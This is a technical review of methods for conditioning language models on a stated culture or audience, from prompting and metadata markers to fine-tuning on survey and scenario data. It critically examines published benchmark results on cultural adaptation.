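# Conditioning language models on a stated culture or audience: methods and limits

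## What it means to condition a model on a culture or an audience

Conditioning a language model on a culture or an audience means giving it information about its readers to try to get text that suits them. The information can come from a sentence in the request, such as "the reader is a Japanese manager", from examples in the training data, or from a direct change to the model's internal workings. One chatbot may serve people in a hundred countries, and without this information it produces whatever text its training made most likely.

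### Replies as probabilities

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. If x is the request and y the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

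The same request can therefore produce many different replies, some far more often than others. Let c be the culture or audience named in the input. The model's behaviour is then p(y | x, c), the probability of reply y given request x and context c. To test whether c affects the replies, researchers hold x fixed, vary c, and compare the replies with one another and with the default behaviour p(y | x). *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 90 papers and found that almost all of them used this method.

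Default behaviour is not neutral, and a formula that Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, give for an ideal model helps to explain why. In the notation used here it reads:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c) · p(c | x), summed over all possible contexts c

The term p(c | x) is an estimate of who the reader is, based on the request alone. Suppose the user shows the model a thermometer and asks for the temperature. The right reply is "104 °F" for an American and "40 °C" for a French person, so the ideal model weights each reply by how likely that kind of reader is. If nearly all the weight falls on one country, the default reply will suit that country's readers even if the request didn't mention them. Real models may not follow the formula, because ordinary training doesn't force a model's estimate of who the user is to agree with the reply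 it then writes.

### How training shapes the distribution

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make each actual next token more probable. All later training is called post-training. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) gives a public dataset for each stage: CulturaX, a cleaned collection of web pages in many languages, for pretraining; Dolci Instruct for fine-tuning on instructions; UltraFeedback, which pairs user prompts with AI feedback, for training on preferences; and OpenThoughts for reasoning.

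Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of requests with good replies. The objective is the same as before, except that developers usually count only the tokens of the reply. Developers can introduce the context c at this stage by giving each example a marker that states its culture, region, domain or task. The model then trains on triples of request, context and reply, and so fits p(y | x, c) directly. If every example comes from one culture and none has a marker, fine-tuning shifts p(y | x) instead, and the model will tend to write for that culture whether or not the user wants it to.

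Preference training uses comparisons between replies instead of example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same request, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred reply a higher score r(x, y). They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model. For each pair, it raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. Neither r(x, y) nor the standard DPO objective contains a separate context variable c. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* that a single reward function averages over people with different values and can leave out minority views. A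 developer could put c into the request or score r(x, y, c), but would then need comparisons from people in each context.

Changing all the weights takes a lot of computing power, so many developers use low-rank adapters. They freeze a weight matrix W and train only a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so the model uses W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the roughly 16.8 million that full fine-tuning adjusts. A company can keep one base model and swap in a different adapter for each country.

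The methods that take the fewest resources leave the model's weights unchanged. One is to use the system prompt, text that most chatbots receive from the operator before the user's message and that the user normally never sees. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes how an operator could use location data to set the cultural framing in the system prompt, without the user typing anything about their culture. Another is activation steering, in which researchers alter the model's internal numerical state as it generates text.

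### Tone, content and values

Changing c can change a reply's tone (politeness, directness, formality), its content (facts, examples, level of detail) and the values it expresses. The example below shows these separately. Someone asks, "Should a person with a fever of 39 °C go to work tomorrow?" The question and replies are invented, and the two national replies rely on generalisations that many Americans and Japanese people would reject.

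| | Reader: an American office worker | Reader: a Japanese manager | Reader: a hospital nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Blunt and friendly: "Stay home." | Polite and indirect: "It may be best to let the person rest." | Brief and technical |
| Content | Converts the fever to about 102 °F; mentions the employer's sick-leave policy | Keeps 39 °C; suggests how to hand over the day's work | Keeps 39 °C; skips the basics and lists signs that call for a doctor |
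| Values | Appeals to the person's own health and choice | Appeals to consideration for the team | Appeals to the duty to protect patients |

All three replies give the same advice. A fourth, written for a reader from a country with a reputation for hard work, might recommend going in because perseverance matters there. The stated context would then have changed the recommendation itself, and far more people would object to that than to a converted temperature.

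The split simplifies an older scheme from *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022), which lists four ways cultures differ in their use of language. Linguistic form and style corresponds to tone. For instance, Polish speakers can phrase an offer of help as a command, where English speakers would find a command rude and expect a question. Content covers two of the categories, common ground (the knowledge a writer can assume readers share) and aboutness (the topics people care to discuss). The fourth category is objectives and values.

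These categories overlap, as Hershcovich and colleagues point out. Japanese formality levels reflect social hierarchy, so a writer who picks a level also takes a position on the reader's rank. The distinction is still useful because success in one category is weak evidence of success in the others. Steerability, or how faithfully a model follows an instruction to take on a perspective or style, could be high for units of measurement and low for politeness in the same model.

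### Explicit and implicit cues

An explicit cue names the culture, while an implicit cue requires the model to infer it from the language of the request, a personal name, a shop or a setting. For example, pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, so "green" is the natural answer for a Japanese reader. A user could give an explicit cue by asking what colour pumpkins are in Japan, or an implicit one by asking in Japanese what colour pumpkins are.

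The example comes from *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025), which uses the distinction to set up four conditions. The researchers ask each question in English or in a local language, with or without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Adding the sentence is a form of cultural prompting, which means naming a culture in the prompt and asking the model to answer for it or from within it. The researchers argue that explicit prompts measure what a model is capable of, while implicit ones are closer to how people actually use chatbots, since few users start a conversation by stating their nationality.

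Cues also vary in strength. Miao and colleagues built conversations in six versions, ranging from a bare question to one in which the user says "I am from France". In between, the user might mention a purchase from Fnac.com, a French retailer, or give a telephone number in the French format. One version replaces every such detail with a generic one, like "an online platform". An input is a grounded context if it contains a cue that points to a particular culture, and a neutral context otherwise.

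Language is the most common implicit cue, but it is unreliable. A text in Spanish might come from Madrid or Mexico City, and one in English from almost anywhere. Hershcovich and colleagues note that a culture can also span several languages, as the fairly uniform culture of the Nordic countries does.

### Why c is usually a country

None of the papers that Adilazuarda and colleagues surveyed explicitly defined culture. Researchers instead used something measurable as a proxy for it. Of 90 papers, 37 used geographical region (most often country), 35 used language, and 17 used both.

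Researchers have decent reasons for using country as a proxy for culture. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) acknowledge in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* that schools, laws, media and political institutions mostly stop at national borders. Most statistics do too, and large surveys publish national results, which researchers can compare a model with. For some questions the proxy is nearly perfect. Miao and colleagues chose units of measurement because each country standardises them, but still had to leave the United Kingdom out of the questions on distance and room size because Britons mix metric and imperial units.

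Country is a much weaker proxy for values. Taras and colleagues argue that a country can stand for a culture only if its residents resemble one another and differ from people elsewhere. They pooled 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries. Knowing someone's country therefore reduces the typical error (the standard deviation) in guessing their values by only about 11%, since the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89. They suggest that occupation and social class may distinguish cultures better than nationality does. The 80% figure comes from questionnaires about values, so it doesn't apply to conventions such as temperature units or phone number formats.

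Borders also cut across cultures or enclose several. Taras and colleagues give the example of Nigeria, which the British created in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 benchmarks (standard test sets for models) in *Hire Your Anthropologist!* and found one that put Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. They object more broadly to treating culture as a property of a population. Anthropologists study it as something people do, argue over and change. A country code records none of that, and it doesn't identify emigrants, ethnic and religious minorities or people with two cultures.

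The distribution p(y | x, c) should still cover a range of replies when c is "Nigeria", because Nigerians differ from one another. Flattening is the loss of that range, so that one typical answer represents everyone. A test that accepts only one correct answer per country cannot detect flattening and may even reward it.

### The surveys and benchmarks

Two survey traditions supply most of the figures on values. The World Values Survey has asked people in over 120 countries about their social, political, religious and cultural values since 1981, and the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* page dates its eighth wave to 2024–2026. Its organisers condense the answers into a map with two axes. World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains that one axis runs from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression, which here means freedom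 from kinship obligations in planning one's life. Researchers often put the same questions to a model and measure how far its answers are from a country's on this map, though others doubt that such scores show real adaptation.

The other tradition began with the psychologist Geert Hofstede, who analysed more than 100,000 questionnaires from IBM employees in 40 countries. His current model scores countries from 0 to 100 on six dimensions:

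- power distance: how far less powerful people accept inequality
- uncertainty avoidance: how much stress an unknown future causes
- individualism against collectivism
- masculinity against femininity: how sharply a society divides gender roles
- long-term against short-term orientation
- indulgence against restraint

In *The concept of culture* (BBVA OpenMind), Hofstede warns against applying his scores to individuals, because they describe societies. A stated context usually describes one reader, so a prompt built from Hofstede scores applies them to an individual, against his advice.

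*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests models on social norms. It uses about 2,600 short scenes, such as a dinner guest who empties his plate, which a language model wrote from the etiquette rules of 75 countries. The model under test must judge whether the behaviour in each scene is acceptable. The prompt gives it the country alone, the country with a general value such as respect for the host, or the specific rule (in Egypt, leave a little food).

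*BLEnD* (2024) tests everyday knowledge, such as what preschool children usually eat as a snack. Myung, Lee and colleagues collected answers from local people in 16 countries and regions and built about 52,600 question-answer pairs in 13 languages. Some questions require a short answer, and the rest are multiple-choice, with answers from other countries as the wrong options. A 2026 research competition added more language-culture pairs (*DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, 2026).

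BBQ tests models for stereotypes. In one item, which Sahu and colleagues reproduce, Tanisha Jackson and Jenny Huynh arrive at a courthouse for a hearing, and the question is which one abstains from drugs. The text gives no clue, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks a name has probably relied on a stereotype.

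## Labelling training examples with their context

Conditional training means training a model on examples that carry a marker c, so that it fits p(y | x, c). It adjusts the weights to maximise

Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, cᵢ), summed over all training examples i

After training, the user or the company running the chatbot sets the marker c, and the model writes text like the training replies with the same marker. The method doesn't need a new network architecture, because the marker is usually a few extra tokens in the input.

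### When a marker has any effect

This objective doesn't require a model to use c. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 copies of the thermometer question, 500 with the marker "United States" and the reply "104 °F", and 500 with the marker "France" and the reply "40 °C". A model that ignores the marker does best by giving each reply a probability of ½, which scores log ½ ≈ −0.69 per example. A model that uses the marker can give the right reply a probability of 1 and score 0, so training pushes the weights towards using it. If all 1,000 replies were "40 °C", both models could score 0, and training would no longer favour using the marker.

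More generally, the most that a marker can add to the average score is the conditional mutual information

I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the reply is. The difference is zero if replies to the same request don't vary with the context. It is also zero if the request already gives the context away. Suppose every American example is in English and every French one is in French. The language then predicts the units perfectly, and the model may never learn to read the marker. A French speaker in Chicago who sets it to "United States" could still get Celsius. For a marker to work, the data must contain similar requests with different markers and different replies.

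### Politeness tags and control codes

In translation from English into German, "you" can become the familiar *du* or the polite *Sie*, and the English sentence often doesn't show which is meant. In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) added a token to the end of the English sentence, T for the familiar form or V for the polite one (after the Latin *tu* and *vos*). They chose the token automatically by applying grammatical rules to the German side of 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles. The rules classed 1.09 million pairs as informal and 0.48 million as polite.

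They then translated 2,000 sentences containing "you" with one trained system, changing only the token. Without a token, the system produced 351 polite translations and 1,471 informal ones. With V it produced 1,728 polite and 64 informal, and with T 28 polite and 1,831 informal. The remaining translations addressed nobody. When the token matched the human translator's choice, BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, rose from 20.7 to 23.9. The token did not always determine the form of address. "You foolish boy" was translated with the informal *du* whatever the token, since people rarely use the polite form in such a phrase.

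In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) extended the approach from one grammatical feature to text in general. They trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text and put a control code at the start of every sequence. The codes took almost no work to produce because they came from the source of the text, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Given the words "A knife", the model continued with a screaming victim under the Horror code and with a four-star product review under the Reviews code. Such samples show that a code can change how the model continues a text, but not how often it does. A text's source is also only a rough substitute for its audience, because it records where the text appeared and not whom the writer had in mind.

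### Training with some markers missing

CTRL always expects a code. Most people who use a chatbot won't supply one, and a model that has trained only on marked requests has had no practice with unmarked ones. The usual remedy is marker dropout, which means removing the marker at random from a share δ of the examples. On average, training then maximises

Σ [(1 − δ) log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, cᵢ) + δ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

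and a single set of weights learns both distributions. On an unmarked request, the best the model can do is to follow Miao and colleagues' formula for an ideal model, with the training data setting the weight of each context. Dropout therefore keeps the model usable without a marker, but the default behaviour still leans towards whichever culture supplied the most examples.

Sennrich and colleagues set δ to 0.5. Half the time, they also gave a random token to sentences whose German version addressed nobody, so that the system would learn to ignore the token when no form of address was needed. This worked, as the number of translations with no form of address in a random sample of 2,000 sentences barely changed: 1,385 without a token, 1,386 with V and 1,365 with T. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) proposes a different schedule for pretraining, in which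 developers put each document's URL in front of it and then leave the URLs out at the end of training.

Dropout can fail, though. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial sequences from 32 related grammars, with up to five markers to identify the grammar. Half the training sequences had markers and half had blanks instead. The researchers then tested how often each model could grammatically complete a sequence that had no markers. Given the first five symbols, a model trained without markers succeeded 81% of the time, and one trained with all five markers never succeeded. Given 25 symbols, they succeeded 82% and 83% of the time. Training with markers had made the model worse at inferring the context from very little text. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a short question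 from a user who states no culture. Artificial grammars differ greatly from human language, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

Users can also name the country in the prompt of an ordinary model, which raises the question of how much the training adds. To separate the effects of training and prompting, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models from scratch on English-language news, either with or without the web address, country and continent at the top of each article. The test questions had answers that depend on the country, such as which agency releases the census figures. The researchers paired each question with two countries and counted a switch if the model's preference moved towards the right answer for both.

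When the prompt supplied the location, a 3-billion-parameter model trained without markers switched for 21.4% of the pairs. Training with markers raised this to 24.1%. For 1-billion-parameter models, the figures were 6.0% and 7.8%. Most of the switching therefore came from naming the country in the prompt, and labelled training added a little. Even the best model failed on about three quarters of the pairs, but these models are very small by current standards, and the switching rate rose steeply with size.

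### Many markers at once

In *Treasure Hunt* (2025), D’souza, Kreutzer and colleagues at the AI company Cohere used markers in fine-tuning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.7 million examples in 23 languages, using 90 markers in 13 categories, including length, domain, task, format, quality, language and style (formal, informal or custom). None of the categories specifies a country or a reader. Where a dataset lacked a label for domain, task or format, another language model assigned one.

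The markers appear twice in each example, once after the request and once before the reply. The example below uses the markers that Sahu and colleagues later adopted for cultural data. The request and most of its tags come from their tagging instructions, and the reply is fictional.

| Part of the example | Text |
|---|---|
| Request | Write a formal email to my boss in Korea. |
| Markers after the request | domain: unspecified; task: writing and communication; culture: dynamics; location: Korea; language: English |
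| Markers before the reply | the same five |
| Reply | Dear Director Kim, I hope this message finds you well. I am writing to ask … |

For half the examples, D'souza and colleagues removed every marker after the request. They also removed about half the markers, at random, from individual examples. The markers before the reply always stayed. If m is the full set and m̃ is what survives after the request, the model learns to maximise log p(y, m | m̃, x), which splits into two parts:

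log p(m | m̃, x) + log p(y | m, m̃, x)

The first part trains the model to infer the missing markers, and the second trains it to write a reply that fits them. A user can then set a marker or leave the model to infer it. The model's ability to infer markers depends heavily on removing whole sets of them during training. With this step, the model inferred the right domain for 74.9% of unmarked test prompts and the right language for 99.2%, compared with 3.3% and 1.2% without it. Higuchi and colleagues did not train their models to predict the markers, which may partly explain the collapse they saw on short prompts.

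The clearest results concern length. The test prompts set a word limit, such as 199 words, and GPT-4o compared the replies that stayed within it with reference answers to produce a win rate.

| Model and input | Replies over the limit | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without markers | 36.6% | 14.4% |
| Trained with markers, which the model infers | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Trained with markers, length marker set in the prompt | 1.25% | 21.2% |
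| Trained with markers, second language model fills them in | 0.75% | 21.9% |

On a set of difficult user requests, training with markers raised the win rate against Google's Gemma2-9B from 32.1% to 37.8%, even though the prompts contained no markers. The gain was larger, at 9.1 points, in domains that each made up less than 5% of the training data. The model also replied in the language the user asked for more often, with its average pass rate over 14 languages rising by about 11 points, although the rate for Turkish fell by 6.

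These are strong results for properties that a program can count or recognise. D'souza and colleagues tested control over length, quality and output language, but not formality, the closest of their categories to tone. A marker such as "Korea" also lacks the exact meaning of a length marker.

### How much of the training data is cultural

Sahu and colleagues applied the same technique to culture, after measuring how much cultural content public training data contain. They used Cohere's Command A model to tag 5.6 million examples from ten datasets by domain, task, location and type of cultural content, and separate software to identify the language. The main types of cultural content are knowledge (facts and customs), preference (values), dynamics (how people behave towards one another) and bias (stereotypes). The culture tag therefore doesn't name a culture, and only the location tag names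 a country. The location tag records the place a text is about, not who the reader is. The email to a boss in Korea is tagged "Korea" whether the sender is Korean or Canadian.

| Training stage | Dataset | Examples tagged | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Instructions | Dolci Instruct | 1,510,000 | 12.1% |
| Preferences | UltraFeedback | 61,900 | 17.9% |
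| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 110,000 | 0.8% |

The share of cultural examples is higher in the preference data than in the instruction data, although Sahu and colleagues describe the pattern as a consistent decline and call it a funnel. The number of cultural examples does fall at that step, from about 182,000 to about 11,000, because the preference dataset is much smaller. Subject matter explains most of the increase in share. Mathematics, which has little cultural content in any of the data, makes up 42% of the tagged instruction data and 4% of the preference data. Within seven of the eleven domains, the preference data have the lower share. In the humanities and arts, for example, it drops from 49% to 36%.

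The drop after pretraining is far larger, but the method probably exaggerates it. The tagger processed whole web documents but only the user's side of the post-training examples, and a long web page is more likely to mention a festival or a local dish than a one-line request is. The web sample also included 10,000 documents for most languages, regardless of how much text exists in them. The researchers left code and tool use out of the instruction sample, which raised its share of examples with cultural references and made the drop look smaller. The datasets also don't all come from the training of one model. These choices can't easily explain a fall from 65% to 12%, but the exact ratio means little.

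In ShareLM, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, 24% of the examples have cultural content, about twice the 12% in the instruction data. In the Aya Dataset, which a multilingual community of contributors wrote by hand, the share is 68%. Post-training data can evidently be rich in cultural content if developers collect it with that aim. Sahu and colleagues found that adding languages brought in more places but soon stopped raising the cultural share, so it is not enough on its own. Coverage of places within a language is also very uneven. Spain accounts for 32% of the located cultural content in the Spanish web text and Mexico for 13%, although Mexico has more than twice as many people.

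### How reliable the tags are

To check the tagger, three people tagged 100 prompts in each of six languages, with Chinese in both its simplified and traditional scripts. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the type of culture, the people's agreement with one another was poor, from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. The tagger's agreement with their majority label ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. Agreement on location was much higher, at 0.85 or above everywhere except Korean (0.49), but it covers only whether a prompt has a location, not which one.

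A second check tested the tagger on prompts from four benchmarks that each represent one type of culture. The tagger gave the expected tag between 68% and 100% of the time, with the 100% for NormAd. These results are less favourable than they look because the tagger's instructions included worked examples from all four benchmarks, which gave it similar prompts with their answers.

The tags are probably accurate enough to show that web text has far more cultural content than mathematics exercises. But they are noisy as training markers, and noise weakens the link between marker and reply that conditional training relies on.

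### Two ways to use the tags

Sahu and colleagues tried the tags in two experiments, both with 3.35-billion-parameter models. They trained the models on a multilingual version of Dolci Instruct with 3.1 million examples, which they made by translating 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages.

One experiment started with a finished model, Tiny Aya Global, and fine-tuned it further on the 15% of the examples with cultural content. The other started with the base model, before any post-training, and fine-tuned it on all the data, with and without markers. The dropout settings came from *Treasure Hunt*. The table gives each starting score or baseline and the change in points. MGSM consists of school mathematics problems and Global MMLU of exam questions, both in many languages.

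| Benchmark | Tiny Aya Global | After fine-tuning on the cultural subset | Base model after fine-tuning on all data | With markers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (social norms) | 70.8 | +0.2 | 65.4 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD (everyday knowledge) | 32.8 | −0.8 | 30.0 | −1.0 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 67.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 | +6.0 |
| MGSM | 60.1 | −5.0 | 55.1 | 0.0 |
| Global MMLU | 53.5 | −1.6 | 44.9 | +2.3 |

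The loss in mathematics after training on the cultural subset looks like catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow set of examples damages abilities that those examples don't exercise. Scores fell in all eleven languages, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Tiny Aya Global had already been trained on a larger and more carefully chosen mix of data, and more training on almost any part of this dataset might have hurt it. Training on a random 15% of the examples would show whether the cultural subset was responsible. The lack of improvement on cultural tests is not very surprising, because translating an English prompt into 66 languages adds no knowledge of 66 cultures. Sahu and colleagues point to better results from data that researchers had deliberately curated for culture.

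The two experiments start from different models, so the larger gain with markers (+8.0 versus +0.2) doesn't show that markers work better. On BBQ, for example, the marked model scores 47.3, a real gain over its own baseline but still about 20 points below Tiny Aya Global.

The headline NormAd figures also come from only one of four ways in which the researchers ran that test. They put the questions in English or in several languages, and had the model either answer directly or reason in writing first. Their appendix gives the scores for all four, from which these changes follow:

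| NormAd setting | Fine-tuning on the cultural subset | Adding markers |
|---|---|---|
| Several languages, direct answer | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| Several languages, reasoning first | +0.4 | −3.9 |
| English, direct answer | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| English, reasoning first | +1.2 | −3.7 |
| Average | +1.3 | +0.8 |

Of the four settings, the one in the main results is the best for markers and the worst for the cultural subset. On average, the two methods are about equal. Markers helped when the model answered directly and hurt when it reasoned first, possibly because the marked model learned to write out its markers before replying. This gives it a small intermediate step when it answers directly, but the step would be redundant when it already writes out its reasoning.

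All these figures come from single training runs, and some average over large differences. Markers left the average mathematics score unchanged, for example, but the Spanish score fell by 12 points and the Chinese score rose by 9. Sahu and colleagues' August 2026 summary on Cohere's website lists the gains on NormAd, BBQ and Global MMLU but omits the loss on BLEnD. That loss is small and may be noise, but a gain would have been surprising, because a marker can help a model select among things it has learned but can't supply facts that were never in the data, such as the name of a snack.

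Neither the main text nor the appendices on training and evaluation specify whether the test prompts contained markers. *Treasure Hunt* left them out by default and let the model infer them. If Sahu and colleagues did the same, the +8.0 measures only how the model's behaviour changes when nobody sets a marker. If they did supply markers, part of the gain could come from the extra information in the prompt, which the unmarked model didn't get. In both cases, they compared a model trained with markers to one trained without, which doesn't show whether the markers give a user control. To test that, they would have to send the marked model the same request twice, with the location set first to Korea and then to Brazil, and compare the replies.

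## Fine-tuning on culture-specific scenarios

Because public post-training datasets contain little cultural content, researchers make their own training examples from surveys, social media posts, web pages and etiquette guides.

### Survey answers

*CultureLLM* (2024) is an early method that later work often uses as a baseline. It turns questions from the World Values Survey, along with the answer that represents a given culture, into training examples. In one, the model rates from 1 to 4 how much it agrees that making one's parents proud is a main goal in life. The method rewords each question many times while keeping the same answer, then fine-tunes a separate model for each culture, such as Arabic or Turkish.

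Fine-tuning on average survey answers teaches a model only a few of a culture's typical attitudes. Researchers who later reproduced the method used 50 survey questions and about 1,000 examples per culture. Rewording the questions makes the model less sensitive to phrasing, but the 1,000 examples still contain only 50 opinions. Because the training targets are averages, they also leave out disagreement. If half of a country's people answered 1 and the other half 3, the average would be 2, which nobody chose, and a model trained on it would give that answer every time.

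Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested whether survey training makes models behave differently for different cultures. They trained a low-rank adapter for each of ten cultures and tested every adapter on every culture's texts. The task was to decide whether a text is offensive, and the score was F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the offensive texts and raises few false alarms. If the training works, the Korean adapter should do best on Korean texts. Their measure of this is

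C-DIST = (1/n) Σ Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ, summed over the n cultures i

where Mⱼᵢ is the F1 score of culture j's adapter on culture i's texts. If every culture's own adapter is the best one for its texts, C-DIST is 1.

With survey data alone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 0.76, and its average F1 score fell from 30.0 to 28.0. The base version, which had no instruction training, improved its F1 score from 23.8 to 27.2. But the share of invalid replies fell from 20% to 15%, so part of that gain probably came from learning the answer format.

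The researchers then added two kinds of narrative: Wikipedia articles about each culture and the short etiquette scenes from NormAd. The table gives C-DIST for three instruction-tuned models.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

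Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that narratives consistently make the adapters more distinct. Their results support this only for survey data combined with NormAd. Wikipedia helped one model slightly and hurt two, and all three sources together were never better than the survey alone.

C-DIST is also flawed because ten identical adapters would score a perfect 1, with each tying for best on its own culture's texts. A low score therefore indicates a problem, but a high one can mean either that the adapters specialised or that training barely changed them. The better evidence for training on scenarios is Llama's F1 score, which rose from 29.6 with survey data to 40.9 with NormAd added. The other two models' scores changed by less than a point.

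Scenarios may help because they show what people do in a situation, which often differs from the values they report in surveys. But a scenario with one correct verdict presents a norm as a rule that everyone in the country follows.

### Community reports and simulated conversations

In *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) condensed people's posts about their own lives into about 12,000 descriptions of cultural behaviour from TikTok and 11,000 from Reddit. Unlike a survey average, the collection keeps different views of the same custom. A model they fine-tuned on it did better on two cultural tasks without having seen examples of them. The approach can teach a model everyday practices that no survey covers, but it will tend to miss people who don't post and customs so ordinary that nobody thinks to mention them.

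Models can also be fine-tuned on simulated conversations. The method in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) has language models role-play social situations, then trains on the conversations, the speakers' intentions and how these relate to culture. This can teach a model how an exchange unfolds over several turns, but the conversations can contain only what the simulating model has already learned about the culture.

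### Whether a region's language is enough

Many countries now have their own "sovereign" models, which developers train further on local languages. If this training also taught models the local culture, nobody would need to build cultural datasets. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does, using six Indian models and six global ones.

Four of the Indian models started from a global model that was also in the study, so the researchers could compare scores before and after the regional training. The table gives accuracy on 46 questions about Indian customs. The questions come from CulturalBench, a multiple-choice test checked by people with local knowledge.

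| Global model | Indian model built on it | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Gajendra-7B | 57% | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B | Airavata-7B | 57% | 52% |
| Gemma-7B | Aryabhatta-8B | 50% | 53% |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | Sarvam-M-24B | 81% | 79% |

On 29 Indian scenarios from NormAd, where the prompt named only the country, Sarvam-M got 35% right, about what guessing would give. The Mistral model it is based on got 61%. Sarvam-M wrongly accepted, for example, passing the salt with the left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful.

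Some of these losses may have little to do with culture. The researchers used the instruction-tuned version of each global model, although developers often start from the version without instruction tuning. Airavata and Gajendra scored close to chance on NormAd even when the prompt stated the rule, which suggests that they had trouble following instructions. Such trouble can't easily explain Sarvam-M's result, because its score on American scenes rose by 4 points.

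The results on values were no better. When the prompt named no country, all six Indian models fell farther from India on the World Values Survey's cultural map than the United States does. Asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 30% of Indians said "very good" and 17% said "very bad". Among Americans, 63% said "very bad", and Sarvam-M gave that answer a probability of 98%. The model leaned towards the American answer and showed far less variety than the people of either country.

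Agarwal and colleagues had 115 Indians write short texts, most of them with autocomplete suggestions from a model. When the topic was food or a public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, including pizza and Oprah Winfrey. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, autocomplete suggested celebrating it with a barbecue. Telling the model that the user was Indian made all the first suggestions Indian, but descriptions such as "spices that tell a story" were still generic.

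The likely reason is the content of the training data. Almost all the Indian models relied on very little data or on instruction data that developers had translated from English. Translated data, like Sahu and colleagues' translated prompts, adds little knowledge of local culture. The researchers suspect that this training can't offset pretraining on mostly Western web text, but they didn't train a model on original Indian texts to check. Krutrim complicates their explanation, because an Indian company seems to have pretrained it from scratch and its answers still leaned towards American opinions. The results show that training on a region's language isn't enough when the content comes from elsewhere.

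### Examples made for a task

*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CultureManager, a system designed to address two failures of earlier fine-tuning. The first is poor transfer. For example, learning how important family is in Turkey doesn't help a model much in recognising Turkish insults. The second is interference. Training on several cultures at once makes a model worse at each, because the same question has different answers in different places.

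To improve transfer, CultureManager makes training data for a particular task:

1. GPT-4o receives the name of a culture, the name of a task and a few unlabelled texts from it, and writes web search queries. One query concerned how Spaniards express negative attitudes on social media.
2. A search program retrieves the top pages from Google, and GPT-4o summarises them.
3. GPT-4o turns the summaries into labelled examples in the format of the task, about 1,000 per culture.

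The researchers train a separate low-rank adapter for each culture to reduce interference. For each input, the base model selects the most relevant culture from a list, and the system activates that culture's adapter. If the model outputs "Others", the system uses no adapter.

The evaluation covered five cultures with two classification tasks each, including hate speech detection in Arabic and spam detection in Turkish. The table gives average F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The prompt baseline adds cultural instructions without training.

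| Culture | Original model | Cultural prompt | CultureLLM, one model per culture | CultureLLM, all cultures pooled | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 56.3 | 49.7 | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.3 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 27.6 | 31.8 | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| Spanish | 48.4 | 52.6 | 53.4 | 50.6 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | 44.1 | 57.4 | 58.5 | 57.9 | 61.7 |

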